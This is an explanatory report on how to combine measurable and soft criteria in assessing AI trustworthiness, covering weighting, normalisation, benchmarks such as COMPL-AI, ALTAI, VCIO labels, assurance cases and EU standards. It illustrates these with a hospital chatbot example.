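|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | A, B, C | Ten points of accuracy make up for ten points of autonomy support, however little of it there is |
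| Geometric mean, equal weights | B, A, C | A loss matters more when the score is already low |
| Floor of 0.5, then arithmetic mean | B, C; A excluded | Nothing makes up for a score below 0.5, but above it anything can |
| Pairwise comparison | A, B, C | It matters which chatbot is better on a criterion, but not by how much |
| Profile without a total | No ranking | Readers may weigh the criteria differently |
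| Qualitative findings can overrule scores | Depends on the findings | One well-documented case can matter more than an average |

### Putting scores on a common scale

Before combining results, evaluators normalise them, which means converting them to a common scale. This is clearly necessary for a measure such as response time in seconds, but even scores that already run from 0 to 1 may not be comparable. The OECD describes several methods. Standardisation counts how many standard deviations a result lies above or below the average. Min-max normalisation gives the worst candidate 0 and the best 1:

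normalised score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

With both methods, a chatbot's score depends on its competitors. Under min-max, A's three scores become 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.667, while B averages 0.500 and C 0.444, so normalisation widens A's narrow lead. The order can also change if a fourth chatbot, D, enters with 0.40 for accuracy, 0.70 for robustness and 0.50 for autonomy support. D has no chance of winning, but its low accuracy extends the range, which raises B's normalised accuracy from 0 to 0.64. B's average rises to 0.712 and overtakes A's, which is still 0.667, so a vendor could help a good product by also entering a bad one.

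Fixed reference points prevent this. The hospital could set 0 at the performance of its current telephone line and 1 at that of an experienced pharmacist, and both points would stay the same whoever entered.

Another problem with soft metrics is that their zero is often arbitrary. An accuracy of 0 means no correct answers, but the nurses could just as well have rated conversations from 1 to 3. If the hospital divided those ratings by 3, autonomy support would be 0.60 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.77 for C. The nurses' judgements would be the same, but A would now have the highest geometric mean, at 0.80 against 0.77. A hospital that uses the geometric mean to guard against weak spots should therefore first define zero in words, for example as a chatbot that overrides the patient in every conversation.

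### What a weight does

The OECD points out that in an arithmetic or geometric mean, a weight determines how much gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another, though people who set weights usually think about how important each criterion is. With equal weights, the hospital's arithmetic mean stays the same if ten more answers in every hundred are wrong and the nurses' average rating rises by 0.2 points. A panel of patients and staff might agree that accuracy and autonomy are equally important but still reject that trade-off.

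Evaluators can ask people to divide 100 points among the criteria, which the OECD considers workable for up to 10 or 12 indicators. They can also use the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare every pair of criteria and rate how much more one matters than the other on a scale from 1 to 9. The answers may contradict each other, as when someone prefers accuracy to robustness, robustness to autonomy support, and autonomy support to accuracy. An advantage of this method is that it measures how inconsistent the answers are.

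Weighting every indicator equally can also give criteria unequal weights. Suppose the vendors add results from a second medical exam, on which all three chatbots score exactly as they did on the first. Accuracy now makes up half of a four-part average, and A's lead over B grows from 0.017 to 0.063. If the hospital instead adds a patient survey that reproduces the nurses' autonomy scores, B leads by 0.063. Questionnaires are especially prone to this double counting because, with the halo effect, an average of several ratings may count one general impression several times.

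A high correlation between two indicators is a warning sign of double counting but doesn't prove it. In an index of how ready firms were for online business, the share of firms using the internet correlated at 0.88 with the share that had a website. The OECD says statistics alone aren't enough to tell whether these are one thing or two. The hospital could ask whether a product might score well on one indicator and badly on the other in a case that matters. That probably wouldn't happen with two general medical exams. Overall accuracy and the detection of emergencies might be closely correlated across products, but a chatbot that is accurate overall and bad at detecting emergencies would be dangerous, so both indicators should be included.

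### The Confiance.ai method

Confiance.ai is a government-funded French research programme on AI for safety-critical industries such as aviation and car manufacturing. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme's four-step method.

First, the evaluators arrange the attributes of trustworthiness in a tree. The root is the overall assessment, and the leaves are attributes specific enough to assess. The main branches are technology, interaction with people, ethics, and the role of intermediaries such as auditors. Some attributes fit on more than one branch. Explainability, for example, concerns both ethics and interaction. Mattioli and colleagues admit that they placed such attributes arbitrarily. The placement could affect a total, because an attribute may get less weight on a branch with many others.

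Next, they choose a metric or an assessment method for each leaf. For a classifier this might be recall, and for training data it might be the share of missing values. Explainability has no agreed scale, so people have to judge the quality of the explanations.

The third step makes the metrics comparable by measuring what each result is worth to the people concerned. A utility function converts each metric to a scale from 0, where the quality is absent, to 1, where the result is fully satisfactory. Mattioli and colleagues recommend constructing this function with MACBETH, a technique in which experts describe in words how much more attractive one level is than another. Pharmacists might consider a rise in accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent a very strong improvement but a rise from 60 to 70 per cent a weak one, because a chatbot would be unsafe at both 60 and 70 per cent. The utility function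 would then be steeper between 80 and 90 than between 60 and 70. This is more informative than min-max normalisation, which does not take people's needs into account.

The last step combines the utilities. Mattioli and colleagues object to a weighted sum because it assumes that the criteria don't interact. They suggest the Choquet integral, which can also give weight to combinations of criteria. In a simple version for the hospital, half of the score is the mean and the other half is the lower of accuracy and autonomy support. B scores 0.717, C 0.675 and A 0.575. This would suit a panel that thinks accurate advice does patients little good if the chatbot forces it on them, a view that a weighted sum can't express.

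A weighted sum of 20 criteria needs 20 weights, but a function that also covers every pair needs up to 210 numbers, so experts have to supply more judgements. *BACQ* (2024), a proposal for benchmarking quantum computers, builds such a function by asking experts to rate the strength of their preferences from "very weak" to "extreme". Few experts could do this reliably for dozens of criteria at once, so it helps that the tree of criteria lets them consider one branch at a time.

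### Confiance.ai in use

In 2023, Mattioli and colleagues were still working on the aggregation step and illustrated only individual metrics. A follow-up, *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), applied tropical algebra, a branch of mathematics in which taking a maximum or minimum replaces addition, to robustness, uncertainty and monitoring. According to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods*, the defence company Thales used the programme's attributes and scores to evaluate software that finds objects in aerial images.

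A 2025 competition on car welds shows the whole calculation. At Renault, human operators inspect the welds on car bodies, and the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* asked for software that could make this inspection more reliable. IRT SystemX's *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge* (2025) offered a first prize of 4,000 euros. The software had to classify photographs of welds as sound, defective or unknown. The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* sets out how the organisers scored the entries, using a weighted mean of six attributes:

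| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 |
| Robustness to blur, lighting, rotation and shifts | 0.25 |
| Detection of images too poor to judge | 0.20 |
| Well-calibrated uncertainty | 0.15 |
| Generalisation to new types of weld | 0.05 |
| Handling of gradual changes in the images | 0.05 |

The organisers therefore used the kind of formula that Mattioli and colleagues had criticised. That is defensible in a competition, because entrants can easily see how to earn points. But the weights let strong results on some criteria largely make up for weak results on others, since software that failed completely on gradual changes would lose only 5 points out of 100. The most important value judgement is in the performance score, where the penalty is 3,000 for passing a defective weld and 30 for rejecting a sound one, so one missed defect counts as much as 100 false alarms.

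The organisers also tested their formula on invented entries. A perfect entry had to score 100, one with about 3 per cent errors around 90, and one that always answered "unknown" around 10. They adjusted the weights and scaling after a warm-up phase, and the *Terms & Conditions* allowed such changes until the second phase began. The hospital could test its own formula on two invented chatbots, one that refuses every question and one that agrees with every patient. If either scores well, the formula is faulty. The hospital should finalise the formula before it sees the real scores, so that nobody can adjust it to favour a particular chatbot.

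The competition uses six attributes, all technical, and drops the branches for ethics and interaction. It is therefore good evidence that the method can combine technical results, but not that it can combine them with soft metrics.

### COMPL-AI and the missing criteria

COMPL-AI's developers started with the EU AI Act and looked for benchmarks that fit its requirements. Ivanov and Penchev (2024), in *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation*, describe the suite of about 27 benchmarks, which the developers ran on 12 language models. None of the models fully complied with the Act's requirements as the developers interpreted them. The benchmarks are spread unevenly over the seven requirements of the EU expert group.

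| EU requirement | What the 2024 benchmarks test |
|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Consistent answers to altered questions; resistance to attempts to take control of the model |
| Privacy and data governance | Bias in training data; memorised copyrighted text; leaks of personal data |
| Transparency | Knowledge, reasoning and coding; calibration; admitting to being an AI; watermarks |
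| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Prejudiced answers; unequal recommendations |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Environmental impact; toxic or harmful answers |
| Human agency and oversight | No technical requirements |
| Accountability | Not listed |

Human agency and oversight, the criterion closest to the hospital's autonomy score, has no tests. Explainability and corrigibility (whether people can correct a system) lack adequate tools. Ivanov and Penchev also report that existing methods for assessing privacy are inadequate, so even a filled row can be weak evidence.

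The transparency row has a different problem because it includes tests of ability, such as the multiple-choice general knowledge test MMLU, under the heading of capabilities and limitations. A provider needs such results to tell users honestly what its model can do. But a high score shows that the model is capable, not that the provider has disclosed the model's limits, so a buyer who averaged the row would mostly be rewarding ability rather than transparency.

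A criterion without a test does not affect the total. The hospital could add its own autonomy score, although that score will be less certain than most of the others. If it has none, it should write "not assessed" in the row so that nobody mistakes the average of the other rows for a complete assessment.

### A profile that shows what to repair

De Santis and Esposito keep their indicators separate in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*. They combine the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment with ISO/IEC 42005, a standard for assessing the impact of AI systems, and match each requirement with an indicator. They applied this method to a system that warns clinicians when patients with chronic conditions may be getting worse.

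Their indicator for human oversight is the median time between a recommendation appearing on a clinician's screen and the clinician accepting, overriding or acknowledging it. In simulated emergencies with a heavy workload, this delay exceeded accepted limits, although the system's uptime was normal. Explanations were available for common recommendations but incomplete for unusual ones, where clinicians would need them most. The profile reported these results separately, which showed the developers what to repair, whereas an average might have let good uptime make up for slow oversight.

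The oversight indicator still needs validation. A clinician who approves every recommendation within a second would get an excellent score while providing no oversight. The hospital could check for this by planting some wrong recommendations and counting how many of them clinicians override.

Z-Inspection, which Ivanov and Penchev also describe, relies more on discussion. An interdisciplinary team examines the claims made for a system and the evidence behind them, works through scenarios of its use, links the problems it finds to ethical principles, and makes recommendations. This suits questions such as who is responsible for bad advice, where a number would add little. But two teams might well reach different conclusions, and comparing forty products this way would take far too long.

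### Interviews and tests that inform each other

Mixed-methods research combines numbers with interviews, observation or group discussion. Researchers may interview people first and use what they learn to write a questionnaire, or run tests first and ask people to explain the results. They may also collect both kinds of evidence at the same time and look for conflicts between them.

In *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot*, Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev (2026) evaluated their own assistant, which turns written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Five experts from one organisation tried it for two weeks, discussed it in a focus group for over three hours, and then filled in questionnaires on usability, trust and the quality of the diagrams.

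| Questionnaire | Average, out of 100 | Range | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 67.2 | 56.3 to 73.4 | 68, an established benchmark |
| Trust | 48.8 | 31.3 to 59.4 | 60, a suggested minimum |
| Quality of the diagrams | 54.4 | 25.0 to 65.6 | None |

Lauer and colleagues emphasise the gap between usability and trust. Both scores are out of 100, but they come from different questionnaires, so subtracting one from the other means little. It is better to compare each score with its own reference value, which usability misses by 0.8 points and trust by 11.2. The study had only five participants, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for average trust runs from about 36 to 62, so even the shortfall in trust is uncertain.

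The answers to single questions are more informative. The experts hardly suspected the assistant of misleading them, but they gave it only 1.8 out of 5 for whether they could rely on it to be correct. The discussion suggested three reasons. Long descriptions produced diagrams that left out part of the process, a request for one change often altered something else, and the assistant didn't ask questions when a description was ambiguous. Some experts had learned to enter long descriptions piece by piece. A developer can act on each of these findings, whereas the three questionnaires' average of 56.8 would only show that something was wrong.

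On some points, the experts were more positive in the questionnaire than in the focus group. They gave the assistant 3.4 out of 5 for handling errors well and mostly disagreed that it couldn't handle them, but in the focus group they complained that they got no guidance when a layout went wrong. They rated the diagrams' level of detail at 3.8, the highest score for quality, although they had said that long descriptions lost content. Perhaps they were thinking of typical cases when they filled in the questionnaire and the worst cases when they talked. The study doesn't show whether this is the reason, but the hospital could find out by asking patients to rate a particular conversation and then explain the rating.

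The hospital should also collect ratings before any group discussion. Lauer and colleagues collected them afterwards, so the experts' answers may partly reflect what others in the group had said, which makes agreement between the two kinds of evidence less convincing.

Suppose patients tell the hospital that chatbot A "keeps on at you" about bleeding. The hospital could count the repeated warnings in the transcripts to see whether the problem is common, then ask other patients at what point a reminder becomes pressure. The hospital should also decide beforehand when a qualitative finding can override the scores. For example, one confirmed piece of dangerous advice might block the purchase, while any other complaint would lead to a further test. Without such a rule, the purchasing committee may consider the interviews only when it dislikes the scores.

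### How firm is the ranking?

Every score has some error, which aggregation carries into the ranking. Suppose each score in the hospital's table has a standard error of 0.03, and the errors are independent. In repeated simulations, the arithmetic mean would put A ahead of B only about three times in four. Reporting that A and B are close would be more honest than ranking them first and second.

Uncertainty analysis measures how such errors and debatable choices affect the result. Sensitivity analysis identifies which of them matter most. The OECD recommends varying the indicators, the normalisation, the weights and the aggregation rule, and reporting the resulting range of ranks. In its worked example, the OECD ranks 23 countries on eight indicators of technological achievement, using five ways of weighting the indicators. Finland is first or joint first every time, but Norway's rank varies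 from 5th to 16th depending on the weighting.

For the hospital, small changes in the weights can change the winner. If autonomy support counts for 37 per cent instead of 33, and accuracy and robustness share the rest equally, B overtakes A on the arithmetic mean. If all possible sets of weights are treated as equally likely, A wins in about 58 per cent of cases, B in 35 per cent and C in the rest. C can win only if robustness has less than about 17 per cent of the weight, so the hospital can drop C unless somebody has a good reason to give robustness so little weight.

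Steinle samples weights in much the same way, and lets users tilt the sample towards the characteristics they value. But Steinle treats a model's share of wins as its trustworthiness score, which is a mistake if the score is meant to show how good the model is. In one of the two sets of tests, ERNIE had the second-highest average of the 21 models and a share of 0.0 per cent. Open Assistant was 17th by average but won 9.8 per cent of the time, because it was strong on fairness. Steinle acknowledges that frequent runners-up get no credit, even when they lose narrowly. With one set of weights, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 71.9 to 71.8. The share of wins helps show how much a choice depends on the weights, and a buyer should read it together with the underlying scores.

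A sensitivity analysis can also spare the hospital unnecessary testing. The choice between A and B depends mostly on A's score of 0.40 for autonomy support and on how much that weakness should count, and asking the chatbots another thousand medical questions would not resolve either issue. It would be more useful to check whether the nurses marked A down for a brusque tone, and to ask the hospital's panel whether a chatbot that really deserves 0.40 is acceptable.

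### The case for and against a single score

The best argument for a single score is that people combine the criteria anyway, and with a formula they do it openly. Steinle criticises researchers who see their results and then argue that their system is the best overall because its strengths outweigh its weaknesses. One team called its network intrusion detection software more dependable than its rivals because it performed best, although several rivals were simpler. A committee that fixes its formula in advance can't do this as easily, and anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them and recalculate. A single score also makes it practical to sort forty products, and the OECD adds that it attracts public attention and can make those responsible more accountable.

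However, a total can hide a serious failure, and it omits anything that could not be measured. It also combines scores of very different quality. The hospital's accuracy figure may be correct to within a few percentage points, while the nurses' autonomy rating might not measure autonomy. Their average, printed to three decimal places, looks as reliable as the accuracy figure. Goodhart's law also applies to a total, because a vendor can raise the total by improving whichever part is easiest.

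The OECD leaves the dispute open and accepts composite indicators as long as the process is transparent and readers can break the result down into its components. ImpactBench's overall letter grade also depends on a weighting, and readers can trace the grade to the underlying conversations. Such transparency is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't justify a weighting that sets a bad trade-off between criteria.

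The hospital needs a total score more when it is comparing many products. With forty, it could apply its floors, use a score to draw up a shortlist, and check that no excluded product would have made the list under slightly different weights. With three, the committee can read all nine numbers in a minute. It should then discuss whether A's accuracy is worth having if patients on blood thinners feel pushed into decisions. Relying on the 0.750 total would settle that question without any discussion.

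## How can certifiers and regulators use criteria that are only partly measurable?

A purchasing committee can discuss several scores and decide. Certifiers and regulators must also treat many vendors alike and defend each ruling to people who took no part in it. To do this, they need a threshold for the score, someone accountable for the decision, and a way for others to contest that decision.

The threshold has to allow for error. Suppose a certifier adopts the hospital's floor of 0.5 for autonomy support, and the standard error is 0.03. To be 95 per cent confident that a chatbot's true score is above the floor, the certifier must require a measured score of about 0.55. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the vendor, which can reduce it by paying for more ratings. Four times as many conversations would halve the standard error and lower the required score to about 0.525. More ratings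 do not make the measure more valid, so the certifier must also decide how much evidence of validity to require.

If the chatbot misleads Maria, the hospital can defend itself by citing the certificate, the certifier by citing the standard, and the vendor by citing both. The certificate should therefore name whoever judged the remaining risk acceptable and whoever can withdraw the certificate.

Both vendors and patients need a way to contest the result. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, sets out a procedure for systems supervised by the Commission's AI Office. Before ruling against a company, the office must send it preliminary findings. The company can see much of the file, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Outside complaints can also prompt the office to act, but the regulation describes the company's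 rights in far more detail than the complainant's. The office mainly supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so national authorities would usually supervise a hospital chatbot built on another company's model.

### ALTAI, a checklist for self-assessment

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) turns the group's seven requirements into questions that an organisation answers about its own system. In shortened form, they include:

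- Could users come to rely on the system too much, and do you have procedures to prevent this?
- Do you keep surveying users on whether they understand its decisions?
- Can independent third parties audit it?
- If it could harm individuals, did you build in a means of redress?

The ALTAI checklist covers agency, accountability and effects on society, for which McCormack and Bendechache found no metrics. In their companion review, they therefore conclude that a complete evaluation still needs a manual questionnaire. ALTAI also prompts organisations to record conflicts between requirements and explain how they resolved them, which few benchmarks do.

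ALTAI's weakness is that a "yes" can mean very little. A hospital that prints "always consult your doctor" under every answer its AI system gives has a procedure against over-reliance, whether or not any patient reads the warning. ALTAI has no pass mark, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the requirements. The group recommends that a multidisciplinary team do the assessment, but its examples of suitable members are mostly staff, from data scientists to managers. Separate questions cover consultation with the people the system affects.

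The answers also depend heavily on who gives them. *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, a study by Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud presented in August 2026, examined a product recommender on a Norwegian marketplace for used goods. The three researchers each completed the online version of ALTAI, which scores every requirement, and two of the company's employees completed it together. One researcher's answers gave a transparency score of zero, the other two researchers' answers gave scores of about 3, and the employees' answers gave a score of about 4.

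The company had bought the recommender ready-made, and its senior staff could not answer several questions about how it worked. That makes its high transparency score hard to believe. But the company scored only 1 to 1.5 on five of the seven requirements, so it was not simply inflating its results.

Tokas and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to missing information and partly to different value judgements, and they cannot separate the two. Better documents would fill in some of the missing information, but the most assessors can do about their value judgements is state them openly. The online tool added to the disagreement because it had no "don't know" option, so people had to guess. Adding one would be an easy improvement. If a vendor answered "don't know" to 30 questions about its own chatbot, a hospital would learn more from those answers than from the score.

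### From a value to a grade and back

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) proposes something closer to measurement. The group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, breaks each value down into criteria, indicators and observables, which gives the model its name, VCIO. One path through its table for transparency looks like this:

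| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Transparency |
| Criterion | Accessibility |
| Indicator | Whether the explanations are intelligible to the people they are meant for |
| Observable, best level | Yes, and the developers have tested this with those people |
| Observable, middle level | People can ask or complain if they don't understand |
| Observable, worst level | No |

The group stresses that nobody can deduce a lower level from a higher one. For a lake, "water quality" might mean quality for drinking or for fish, and a low phosphate level is better for drinking than for fish. People have to argue for each step, and the group wants them to draw on technical and scientific advice.

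An assessor then works back up. Each value gets a letter from A to G on a label modelled on the EU's energy label, an idea the AI Nutrition Label later adapted. The group leaves open which observable earns which letter, but suppose the three levels above earn A, C and G. The hospital's chatbot gets a C on one transparency indicator, because patients can ask about its explanations but nobody has tested those explanations, and an A on the other eleven. If A counts as 7 points and G as 1, the average is 6.8, which rounds to an A. The group rejects averaging because it regards every indicator as necessary, and recommends minimum requirements instead. In the strictest version, the weakest indicator sets the grade, so the chatbot gets a C for transparency.

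This rule stops a vendor from hiding a weak spot, but it also lets a single mistake by an assessor lower the whole grade. If assessors wrongly mark down one indicator in twenty, and their errors are independent, a chatbot that deserves an A on all twelve will miss its A 46 per cent of the time. A vendor stuck at C also has little reason to improve anything except the weakest indicator. The group suggests adding a plus sign to the grade for better results on other indicators. A certifier should also have a second assessor check whichever indicator decides the grade.

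Many of the observables record what an organisation did, not the results. For example, the best level in the table requires a test with the intended audience but does not set a minimum share of people who must understand. A hospital could add one, such as nine patients in ten.

The label describes a system without regard to its use, so the group sets the threshold separately, with a risk matrix. Its two axes are how much harm the system could do and how much people depend on its decisions. People depend on them less if a human checks the decisions, if they can switch to something else, or if they can get a decision corrected. The same recommendation software would sit low on both axes when it picks clothing advertisements and high on both when it decides who gets a medicine. The matrix has five classes, from systems that need no regulation to uses that regulators should forbid. A regulator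 might then require at least a B on every value in the middle class. The hospital's chatbot would rank higher in the matrix at night, when Maria can't reach the ward.

VDE turned the model into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012, in 2022. It covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability, and lets users set their own minimum grades. The German programme MISSION KI later used the same approach in a voluntary quality standard for systems below the AI Act's high-risk category.

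### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that a system has some property in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. British regulators made one type, the safety case, compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Christopher Burr and David Leslie, then both at the Alan Turing Institute, proposed using assurance cases for ethical claims about AI.

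Suppose the hospital wants to show that users can contest the chatbot's advice. It first has to define this, so it claims that a patient who doubts the chatbot's advice about a medicine can get a pharmacist to review it within two hours. The claim includes a pharmacist's review because a chatbot that apologises and changes its answer whenever a patient objects would be easy to contest in one sense, but nobody would have checked the advice. The figures in this sketch are invented.

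| Supporting claim | Evidence from a three-month pilot | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients know that they can object | 52 of 60 patients could explain how | All 60 had volunteered for a test |
| They can do it without help | 18 of 20 sent an objection unaided | None of the 20 used a screen reader |
| A pharmacist replies within two hours | 190 of 200 replies were on time | All ten late replies came at night |
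| Pharmacists correct bad advice | They corrected 17 of 20 errors that the hospital had planted | Patients may not object to a plausible error |

Specialists call such doubts defeaters, because any of them could defeat the argument. Here the doubt about late replies matters most. Overall, 95 per cent of replies were on time, but if only 25 of the 200 objections came at night, 40 per cent of those got a late reply. The hospital can pay for a night pharmacist, or narrow its claim to daytime and tell patients so. Few grades would be detailed enough to lead to either decision.

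Improving the procedure can't remove the last doubt, because a patient who believes a wrong answer has no reason to contest it. The right to object therefore doesn't make up for poor accuracy. A reviewer can also challenge the argument itself. Even if all four claims are true, patients might stay silent to avoid annoying the ward staff, and the hospital would then need a fifth claim, supported by evidence from interviews.

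The three instruments handle the decision differently:

| | ALTAI | VCIO label | Assurance case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None | A minimum grade, which a regulator can set by risk class | Part of the claim, such as "within two hours" |
| Who makes the judgement | The organisation itself | The vendor, or an outside body if a regulator requires one | The organisation, ideally with an independent reviewer |
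| How to contest it | Ask for the documents behind an answer | Dispute the recorded level or the table of levels | Dispute the evidence, the claim or the step between them |

A buyer can compare the labels of forty products in an afternoon, but could not read forty assurance cases. An assurance case is worth the weeks it takes when the buyer is about to give one of those products to people on blood thinners. ALTAI is most useful earlier, when a team still has to find out which questions it can't answer.

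### Where official schemes stand in December 2026

The EU relies on harmonised standards to turn the AI Act's general requirements into technical detail. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them in a joint committee, JTC 21. If the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the corresponding part of the law.

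The first of them is EN 18286, which gained this status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard concerns the provider's quality management system, meaning how a company organises, controls and documents its work. Complying with it doesn't establish whether a particular chatbot respects patients. The standards closest to that question are the three parts of the "AI trustworthiness framework", on logging, transparency and human oversight. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, all three were still drafts in July, as were the standards on risk management and bias. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to have the delayed standards ready by the end of 2026.

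The delay has pushed back the law's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). If the hospital's chatbot counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the later date probably applies. A recital in the official text of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Until the standards arrive, a provider can consult an unofficial translation of the Act into tests, such as COMPL-AI, but following it brings no presumption of compliance.

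In the United States, NIST's framework is voluntary and does not lead to certification. NIST has focused on evaluation methods. Its ARIA programme, which began in 2024, combines model tests, deliberate attempts to make the model fail, and sessions in which people use it much as they normally would. In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance on running automated benchmarks for language models and reporting the results. A certifier could draw on both, but would still have to set the threshold for passing.

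Singapore's AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, combines the two kinds of evidence in one report covering eleven principles. A company runs technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. For the other principles, including human agency and oversight, it answers questions about its processes and provides supporting documents. A separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests language models. AI Verify would give the hospital a number for robustness and documents for oversight, which accurately reflects what anyone can currently measure. But AI Verify sets no ethical standards, and a completed report doesn't guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias.

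### Can regulators rely on benchmarks instead?

The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) gives regulators reasons to be cautious about relying on test scores instead of documents. The centre, the Commission's research service, reviewed about 110 studies of the shortcomings of AI benchmarks and sorted the problems into nine groups. Some, such as poorly defined concepts, also appear in the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. The centre adds that companies use benchmarks to advertise, which discourages self-criticism, and that models may outgrow a test before regulators have adopted it. It also warns that benchmarks for fairness and bias can give a false sense of certainty.

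Because the review collected studies that criticise benchmarks, it can't show how common each fault is. It also covers only tests that run without direct human involvement, so it offers little evidence about questionnaires or nurses' ratings, although its advice applies to them fairly well. The Joint Research Centre wants benchmarks to be well documented, with clearly defined tasks and metrics, to take account of different cultures, to report errors and side effects alongside performance, and to change often enough to prevent gaming. It also sees an important role for policymakers in helping to assess which benchmarks deserve trust. A regulator could help by publishing a list of accepted tests, each with its permitted use and an expiry date.

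### Paperwork and hidden choices

Critics object that checklists, labels and standards reward companies for producing documents. The AI Ethics Impact Group itself warns that rules about process alone invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. Assurance cases have the same problem. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had the right form, but hardly anyone had used it to look for danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open.

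Another complaint is that standards bodies make value choices out of public view. For example, people drafting a standard on human oversight have to decide how soon a person must be able to step in. They can leave that choice to vendors by writing "in good time", or set one limit for every patient in Europe by writing "within one working day".

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards. The European Commission replied that standardisation is a "private, independently operating activity" and that it checks the resulting standards against the law. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote. The Commission had earlier told the group that the department in charge held no documents showing which organisations the experts work for, so outsiders can't easily test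 the complaint.

Some evidence does point to wide participation in standard-setting. Hallensleben (2025), a lead author of the VCIO model who has also chaired JTC 21, counts about 200 experts from some 25 countries on the committee. The consumer organisation ANEC took part in EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission requires a report every six months on how well smaller companies and civil society are represented, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard after its publication. But haste works against wide participation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group of already active experts to speed up six of the most delayed drafts.

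The main reply to both complaints, as with written rubrics, is that outsiders can audit a documented judgement. An auditor can recount the hospital's 190 timely replies, and a patients' group can argue that two hours is too long for someone who may be bleeding. The Nimrod review was such an audit, though it came after the crash. The reply is weaker for standards bodies, whose discussions and membership are harder to inspect. Publishing the experts' affiliations and the reasons for each contested threshold would partly address this problem.

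### Do assessments change systems?

There is little direct evidence that self-assessments improve products. The researchers who tried ALTAI in Norway found that it helped them discuss the recommender and notice concerns. They asked the company whether the analysis had been useful for judging the product's quality or would affect its future service, and the company's answer began "Very little useful". The study covered one product and did not follow it afterwards, so it can't rule out later changes.

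Public audits by outsiders have a better record. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female and published the error rates, which were highest for women with darker skin. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies not named in the first audit had error rates of 22.5 and 31.4 per cent for the same group. This comparison makes it likely that the publicity caused the improvement, but doesn't prove it, because nobody had measured those two companies before.

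That audit had a clear metric, independent testers and named companies, while a self-assessment of autonomy support usually has none of these. Even when the metric is soft, a certifier can use independent testers and name the companies. When a certificate comes up for renewal, the certifier can also ask the vendor to list the changes it made because of the last assessment. If the vendor has none to list after three years, its chatbot may have been excellent from the start, but the certifier should read some of the chatbot's conversations before assuming so.
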